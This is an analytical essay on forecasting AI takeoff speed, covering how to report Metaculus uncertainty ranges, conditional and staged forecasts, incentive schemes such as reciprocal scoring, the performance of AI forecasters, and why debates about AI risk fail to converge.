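The paper gave a 95% confidence interval of 22.1% to 23.7% for the experts' average. This interval covers only sampling error. The middle half of the individual answers spanned a much wider range, from 10% to 30%. Neither range accounts for the possibility that the number measures something other than what it is meant to measure.

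A report on takeoff could easily confuse the share of respondents who hold a view with the probability they give an event. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 54% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion had about an even chance or better of being right, which does not mean that researchers see a 54% chance of an intelligence explosion.

The answer format can matter as much as the question. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of unlikely events such as being struck by lightning. The author who replied considered this a problem specific to measuring very low probabilities. Even so, the survey result is a reason to be careful with the 1.2% on question 9062 for a gap of under a day, which people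 produced by dragging curves along a scale.

### Showing the whole curve

Readers who want a probability for some other length of gap need the full distribution, which Metaculus has offered as a density curve and a cumulative curve. The density curve is higher where outcomes are more likely, and the cumulative curve shows the chance that the gap is at most a given length.

A cumulative curve is better than a density curve for showing a takeoff forecast. A density curve changes shape with the time axis, because its height measures probability per month on a linear axis and probability per doubling of time on a logarithmic one. If the October 2026 forecast were exactly lognormal, its density would peak at 28 months on a logarithmic axis and at about 19 days on a linear one. A reader who took the peak for the crowd's best guess would get a very different forecast from each plot. On a cumulative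 curve, the value at one year is the same on both axes.

A few points from the cumulative curve also fit in a table:

| Gap of at most | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.2% | Published, July 2025 |
| 8.45 months | 25% | Published, October 2026 |
| 1 year | about 32% | Estimated |
| 28.1 months | 50% | Published, October 2026 |
| 5 years | about 64% | Estimated |
| 117 months | 75% | Published, October 2026 |
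| 50 years | about 88% | Published, July 2025 |

A logarithmic axis makes the short gaps visible. On a plain axis from zero to 600 months, the first year takes up 2% of the width, so about a third of the probability is squeezed against the left edge. On a logarithmic axis from one day to 600 months, the first year takes up about 60%. But some readers will think a year and ten years are close together, so the chart should have labels at a day, a month, a year and ten years.

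Showing several questions together helps readers see how much depends on the definitions. In October 2025, Metaculus displayed question 9062 beside the question about a superintelligent oracle. A careful reader comparing the two brackets could have spotted that the upper quartiles were in the wrong order. Adding a question about growth would also help, because a two-year gap can be compatible with a slow takeoff by the output test. Each forecast needs its own number of forecasters beside it, since the crowds differ.

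### What ranges do to readers' trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) describes five experiments that found little evidence that numerical ranges make readers trust numbers less, a common worry among people who publish them. Communicating uncertainty reduced trust in the numbers slightly overall, and explicit statements in words had more effect than ranges. Participants generally noticed the uncertainty, except when only a word like "about" or "estimated" implied it, so writing "about 28 months" is unlikely to tell readers much about the uncertainty.

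A vague warning about uncertainty may be worse than none. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) found that people trusted information less when told only that it was uncertain than when given a numerical range. The effect on trust in the source was inconsistent. The researchers advise against replacing a known range with a general statement that there is some uncertainty. A story about a takeoff forecast does this if it ends with "such forecasts are highly uncertain" but leaves out the range.

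These results may not carry over fully to takeoff. The 2020 experiments were about measurable facts, and few official statistics have a range whose upper end is 14 times its lower end. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, reports that people may be more receptive to guidance when its range is narrow. That is a reason to report the middle half of the forecast rather than the 90% range, which runs from roughly one month to 58 years on a simple fit. I think reporting the middle half is acceptable if writers state that it covers only half the probability.

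Reporting uncertainty can also change what people plan to do. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (2025) reports randomised trials in Norway and the United States that told people about the benefits of wearing glasses as protection against COVID-19. People who saw a margin of error were less likely to say they would wear glasses. In the Norwegian trial, a margin of error with plain-language wording also made the information seem less trustworthy, but the drop in the American trial was smaller and not statistically significant.

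Reporting a takeoff range might make some readers more worried, because it includes outcomes much faster than the median as well as slower ones. None of these experiments tested that, though someone campaigning for preparations might be tempted by their results to leave out the range.

Showing conflicting forecasts side by side may also make their sources seem less credible. *Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025) describes an experiment about a medicine in which people gave sources an average credibility score of 49 when their information was ambiguous and 38 when it conflicted. Presenting the sources as doctors raised both scores but left the difference almost unchanged. A report that shows two takeoff forecasts should explain why they differ, for example because they start from different milestones, so that readers don't mistake a difference in definitions for a contradiction.

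*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* suggests that showing gaps in the evidence, such as empty cells in a standard table, could make an authoritative source more credible. A report on takeoff should therefore keep the row for track record in its table, even though the entry for takeoff is "none".

### Whether the climate panel's scales would work

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has faced a similar problem for decades. *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* describes the two scales the IPCC uses. The likelihood scale assigns standard terms to ranges of probability, so "unlikely" means 0–33% and "very unlikely" means 0–10%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high, based on how good and consistent the evidence is and how far experts agree.

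Reporting a probability separately from the strength of its support suits takeoff forecasts in principle. The Metaculus crowd gives a 50% chance of a gap under 28 months, the same probability as a fair coin landing heads, but the coin's probability has far better support.

The likelihood words would make the forecast less clear. A 32% chance of a gap under a year counts as "unlikely", while 34% would count as "about as likely as not", even though that two-point difference is much smaller than the error in the forecast. "Unlikely" also sounds like something a planner can ignore, but a roughly one-in-three chance of having less than a year to respond is too high to ignore.

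People interpret probability words differently. One person may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Official scales differ too. "Very unlikely" means 0–10% to the IPCC, but 5–20% in the US intelligence guidelines tested in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). Giving readers the IPCC's conversion table helps only slightly, and they still tend to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones, as the European Food Safety Authority notes in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Metaculus forecasters already give numbers, so there is no reason to translate them into words.

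The confidence scale is more useful, but almost every statement about takeoff speed would get a low rating, because nobody has observed a takeoff and the theories conflict. A low rating would help a reader compare the forecast with one about an election, but it wouldn't help much in choosing between two takeoff forecasts.

Readers might also struggle to combine the ratings, since IPCC authors and readers have long been confused about how the two scales relate. Someone who saw "8 to 117 months, low confidence" might widen the range, although forecasters had already widened their curves to allow for weak evidence. The range may not account for the chance that the whole crowd shares a mistake.

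Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, used a simpler label in a report on AI scenarios for 2030. They said readers should treat the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", where a resilient forecast is one that new information is unlikely to change much. They also stated that the probabilities were medians and that an average of five or six people answered each question.

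For question 9062, the report can give past values of the forecast instead of a label. For example, it can state that the median fell from 42 months to 28 in about two years. Past values show how far the forecast has moved, but not whether it has become more accurate.

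## Ways to improve the forecasts and their error bars

A forecast improves when its probabilities come closer to how often things happen, or when forecasters learn something relevant. Either improvement can widen the range. Metaculus could make the 8.45 to 117 month range much narrower by averaging quantiles instead of probabilities, without anyone learning more about takeoff.

### Questions that resolve soon

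Nobody can score a forecast of the gap until after weak AGI arrives, but people can forecast possible early signs of a fast takeoff. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones. They consider AI speeding up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They also suggest events that should make planners reconsider slow scenarios, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Forecasters could also predict whether the pace of research at a leading company will stay at twice its 2025 level for a full year.

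Questions like these would slowly build a track record. Suppose a forecaster says 70% each time, and we want to know whether the events happen 70% of the time or only 60%. By the usual statistical standards, that takes about 180 independent questions. AI questions are not independent, so it would take more of them.

A single result can still change a forecast of takeoff through Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the gap is short) / (chance of the result if it isn't)

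A forecaster might start with the estimated 32% chance of a gap under twelve months, which is odds of 0.47. She might also think a sustained doubling of research pace has a 60% chance of happening if the gap will be that short and 20% if it will be longer. If the doubling happens, her odds triple to 1.41 and her probability rises to 59%; otherwise, it falls to 19%. She gives the doubling a 33% chance, and the average of 59% and 19%, weighted by the chance of each result, is the 32% she started with.

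If the indicator is only weakly linked to takeoff, with chances of 40% and 30%, a Yes raises her forecast to 39% and a No lowers it to 29%, and neither result should change anyone's plans much.

| Indicator | Chance of Yes if the gap is under a year | Chance of Yes otherwise | Forecast after Yes | Forecast after No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong link | 60% | 20% | 59% | 19% |
| Strong link, but the measurement is wrong a quarter of the time | 55% | 35% | 43% | 25% |
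| Weak link | 40% | 30% | 39% | 29% |
| Almost certain to happen | 99% | 90% | 34% | 4% |

If the strong indicator resolves Yes, the forecaster moves closer to 50%, so she is less sure whether the gap will be under a year, but she has still learned something important.

Measurement error is a serious problem for a question about research pace. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic included values below and above two, so a question about whether the pace had doubled would have had no clear answer. Companies also hold most of the data, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share it unless their competitors do too.

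The last row of the table resembles a result from METR's pilot survey. Experts and superforecasters agreed that they would learn little about whether progress would triple in speed if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of roughly day-long research tasks. Many already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. AI failing to do so would have been more informative, but forecasters thought that unlikely.

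McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to find better indicators. They asked experts to draw simplified networks of questions that lead to a long-run question, and looked for the questions whose answers would be most informative. The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. Its long-run question was whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) combines that question with the four most informative nearer-term ones. Users can forecast the long-run outcome assuming an indicator happens and assuming it doesn't.

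The same format would suit takeoff, because each pair of answers shows how strongly forecasters think the indicator and the outcome are linked. The answers can also be checked for consistency. If the crowd gives the indicator a 33% chance, and gives the outcome a 59% chance if the indicator occurs and 19% if it doesn't, its overall forecast should be about 32%. If it answers 45% when asked directly, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

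But judging how strong the link is requires a view about takeoff. Someone who thinks scarce chips will hold back superintelligence, however fast research becomes, will call the indicator weak. Resolving the indicator doesn't show whether they are right.

### Splitting the gap into stages

A forecaster could also estimate the gap in stages, first from weak AGI to an AI that can write all of a company's software, then to one that can do all its research, and finally to superintelligence. She may know more about some stages than others, and separate estimates let other people see which stage makes her total so long or short.

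Suppose a forecaster thinks each stage will take either 2 months or 20, with equal chances. The total time depends heavily on how the stages are linked.

| Link between stages | 6 months in total | 24 months | 42 months | 60 months | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 15.6 months |
| Partial | 31% | 19% | 19% | 31% | 22.0 months |
| Complete | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 27.0 months |

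In the middle row, there is a 50% chance that a common cause, such as chip supply, makes all the stages fast or all of them slow. Otherwise the stages are independent. The average total is 33 months in every row, but finishing within a year is 2.5 times as likely with this partial link as with no link.

For *n* stages that each have a standard deviation of σ, with a correlation of ρ between any two, the standard deviation of the total is

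σ √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is zero, long stages tend to cancel out short ones, and the total looks more predictable than it is. Forecasters can make this worse by splitting the gap into more stages, which narrows the error bars without adding any information. The standard deviation of one stage here is 82% of its average length, but the standard deviation of the total of twelve such independent stages would be only 24% of its average.

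The remedy is to ask about each stage assuming particular outcomes for the earlier ones. With the partial link, the first stage has a 50% chance of being fast. If it is, the second has a 75% chance of being fast, and if both are, the third has an 83% chance. The chance that all three are fast is therefore 31%. A forecaster who treats the stages as independent, with a 50% chance for each, gets 12.5%. A simulation can also account for the link by letting one uncertain input affect several stages, as the AI Futures Project's model does.

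*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting your own probabilities into someone else's breakdown of a forecast into stages. If two people still disagree after using the same stages, they can find which stage they disagree on. If they agree on every stage but their original overall forecasts differed, one of them probably left something out or combined the stages badly.

Decomposition doesn't protect against a bad choice of stages. An AI might be able to do a company's research before anyone certifies weak AGI, in which case the first stages would have negative lengths. A mistake in the structure affects everyone who uses it, as the AI Futures Project found when it revised its model. A crowd of 357 is already small for one question, so dividing it among several conditional questions would leave few answers to each.

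### Why a conditional forecast is not advice

Sarma and colleagues also want questions that compare the future under different policies, because officials can do little with a forecast that leaves out their choices. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance of a gap of less than a year if governments require licences for the largest AI training runs, and the chance if they don't. But subtracting one estimate from the other doesn't give the effect of licensing.

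Suppose governments are much more likely to introduce licences if AI progress becomes alarming, and that alarming progress also makes a short gap more likely:

| AI progress | Probability | Chance of licences | Chance of a gap under a year with licences | Chance without licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 40% | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Calm | 60% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

Licences lower the chance of a short gap in both situations, and introducing them in every future would reduce it from 33% to 26%. But the correct conditional forecasts are 44% with licences and 21% without, because progress was already alarming in most of the futures with licences. An official who read these forecasts as effects would wrongly conclude that licensing doubles the chance of a short gap.

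One solution is to include the common cause in the question and compare forecasts that assume the same value for it. Astral Codex Ten explains that forecasters can get closer to a causal answer by adding more such variables, but ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations. That is too many to ask people to forecast, though an AI could do it at modest cost. The answer still depends on including the right variables.

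Causal forecasts are hard to test because the world follows only one course. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to observe the range of outcomes and the effect of the change. This may show whether a forecaster can tell a conditional question from a causal one, though someone who is good at Freeciv may not understand takeoff.

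FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for a commercial AI forecasting tool, directs users to a separate function when they control the condition.

### Paying people before the answer is known

Question 9062 offers forecasters almost no reward during their lifetimes, and a market on it would lock up traders' money for years. Some payment schemes avoid the wait by paying forecasters based on other people's forecasts instead of the outcome.

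In reciprocal scoring, the organisers divide forecasters into groups and pay each person according to how closely she predicts another group's median answer. If the groups are similar and she thinks the others will work as hard as she does, her best guess about their answer is usually her own honest estimate. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as the last forecast is in.

The incentive fails for someone with unusual information. Suppose she works at an AI company and believes a gap under a year has a 50% chance, but expects the other group to say 25%. She earns most by answering 25%, so the organisers never learn what she knows. And if both groups make the same mistake, everyone gets a nearly perfect score.

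A self-resolving market asks people to forecast in turn, each seeing the earlier forecasts. After every forecast there is a small chance that the market ends. The final forecast, *q*, then stands in for the outcome. One rule pays a person who moved the probability from *a* to *b*

q ln(b/a) + (1 − q) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

If a forecaster raises the probability from 30% to 40% and the final forecast is 45%, she earns 0.045 units. If later forecasters move it back to 30%, she loses 0.022. She therefore profits from evidence that persuades later forecasters, which makes this scheme better than reciprocal scoring for people with new information, provided they can share it. But she loses money if later forecasters reject her evidence, even when it is correct. Forecasters can also settle on a number only because they expect others to repeat it, and the 28.1 months on Metaculus would be an obvious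 candidate.

"Surprisingly popular" weighting tries to find people who know something the crowd doesn't. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Suppose 40% of a crowd expects a gap under a year. Those people predict that 30% of the crowd will agree with them, while the rest predict 20%. The average prediction is 24%, so the short gap is more popular than the crowd expected. For two answers, the method multiplies each answer's share of the vote by a ratio of these predictions:

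score for a short gap = 0.40 × 0.70 / 0.20 = 1.4

score for a long gap = 0.60 × 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.17

The short gap wins easily, even though most people voted against it. The idea is that people with special knowledge usually realise that others lack it, while people without it assume that most others think as they do.

*Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables* (Servan-Schreiber and Balick, 2021) describes how the forecasting company Hypermind extended this to numeric questions. Each user draws one curve for her own forecast and another for what she thinks the crowd will say. The software divides the scale into a few hundred narrow bins, scores each bin from both sets of curves, and uses the scores as a new probability curve. Hypermind applied the method to 59 people's forecasts of a quantity of computing power in a contest about AI in 2030.

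This method combines forecasts, but organisers still have to decide what to pay for. They can reward predictions about the crowd's answer as soon as the contest closes, because that answer is then known. If they paid only for those predictions, people would have no reason to be careful with their own forecasts, so organisers would need to reward these too, perhaps with a bonus for answers that turn out to be surprisingly popular.

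The method has a problem in the tails of a takeoff forecast, because it divides by the probabilities people expect the crowd to give, and the result can become enormous when these are tiny. Servan-Schreiber and Balick prevent this by setting a minimum for the divisor and ignoring anyone who puts less than 0.05 probability in a bin. The chance of a gap under a day or over fifty years would then depend largely on these settings, though they may be reasonable near the middle of a curve. The original proof is also about choosing the correct answer from a list, not finding the right width for a range.

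This method also fails to correct errors that the whole crowd shares. If nobody in the crowd knows about a bottleneck in chip production, no answer that accounts for it can be surprisingly popular. The weighting could even worsen the bias from self-selection. If the crowd contains many people who expect a fast takeoff, and the other forecasters underestimate how many, the method will treat the unexpected popularity of that view as a sign of hidden knowledge.

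### AI forecasters

AI systems can now compete with the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The contest had hundreds of entrants and included questions on the price of oil and the spread of a virus. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan developer, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning, Astral Codex Ten reported.

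The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a larger comparison, based on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about real events. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median. The institute cautions that the confidence intervals overlap a great deal. It also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to compare AI with people who answered different questions two years earlier. The statistical adjustment it uses to do this becomes less reliable with time.

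The main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is this frozen human baseline. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute accepts the point and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark doesn't test ranges, so an AI could match superforecasters on it and still be bad at drawing a curve for question 9062. The institute planned to add questions about quantiles, which would help fill this gap.

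Some of the AI systems' skill may come from copying the market price, which ForecastBench gives entrants for questions about markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had scored worse than that price. None had beaten it once he allowed for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion about language models, but finds that superforecasters added far more information in the one human round available.

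Copying a market's forecast works for an election on which thousands of people have bet, but it would be useless for takeoff, where the markets are tiny. An AI that copied the Metaculus forecast of 28.1 months would add no information, and if people then consulted the AI before forecasting, that figure would appear to have independent support.

The main attraction of AI forecasters is that they are cheap and fast. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. Metaculus has released a tool called Autocast, which the commentator Richard Hanania says can forecast almost any question. He and Metaculus's director of product, Sylvain Chevalier, used it to ask whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Someone could use a tool like this to ask about the gap using several starting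 points, or to fill in every branch of a conditional tree. The answers would at least show how much the forecast depends on the wording.

Nobody knows whether AI forecasters would be accurate. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage in forecasts that span years. AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment in which an AI with no knowledge of modern events would forecast them, but completely removing that knowledge from a model is difficult.

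Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. This matters because cheap AI forecasts would be most useful for conditional trees and decomposition. According to Astral Codex Ten, the systems were still behind top superforecasters, and experts expect gradual improvement.

Like human forecasters, AI systems have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, during the year. Astral Codex Ten lists this forecast among their failures. Some experts regard the misses since 2022 as one large correlated error that may not continue. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates, which works well elsewhere, works badly for AI. Telling an AI forecaster to assume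 that the fast view is right doesn't help much, because the forecaster just raises all its estimates about AI without working out what else would follow.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, adds that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident. People make these mistakes too, but a hundred copies of one model may all make them at once. If their forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging a hundred forecasts reduces the error by only about 10%. Developers try to lower the correlation by combining models from different companies, though these models learn from much of the same text.

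Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces that Metaculus will publish its own AI-generated forecasts on all of the contest's roughly 35 questions, which should resolve by the end of 2027. If some of the questions were about AI research, people and AI systems would be forecasting the same indicators at the same time. This would be a modest first test of who is better calibrated, though 35 questions are too few to settle it.

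### Why debate doesn't bring forecasts together

Discussion should help when forecasters disagree because they have different information, but it hardly changed participants' beliefs in a 2023 study of AI risk. That April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about the risk of an AI catastrophe. They took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and spent a long time with each other's arguments. The journalist Dylan Matthews concludes that neither a lack of information nor a lack of exposure to other views can explain the disagreement. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the exercise as a study of the limits of such collaborations.

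Sceptics and concerned participants wanted different kinds of evidence. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that theoretical arguments generally did not persuade sceptics, but that they would change their minds if AI demonstrated dangerous abilities in practice. The questions that mattered most to them were about such demonstrations and about lethal technologies. Concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also worry less if years went by without dangerous abilities appearing.

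Some of the disagreement was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. A gap question removes part of this disagreement because forecasters don't have to give a date.

Views may also stay apart because, under Bayes' rule, one result can raise both camps' forecasts without bringing them closer. Suppose one camp gives a gap under a year a 60% chance and another gives it 10%. If both accept the strong indicator described earlier, a Yes multiplies each camp's odds by three. Their forecasts rise to 82% and 25%, further apart than before. One result can bring the camps closer if they disagree about how strongly the indicator is linked to a short gap, as seems to have happened with month-long research projects in METR's pilot. Otherwise it takes a series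 of results. If five independent indicators of the same strength all came out Yes, the camps would be at 99.7% and 96%.

A takeoff tournament should include many indicators, chosen both by people who expect a fast takeoff and by people who expect a slow one. Before each indicator resolves, both camps could publish what they would conclude from a Yes and from a No. Metaculus could also show each camp's forecast curves separately, so that readers could see which camp moved when the combined median changed.
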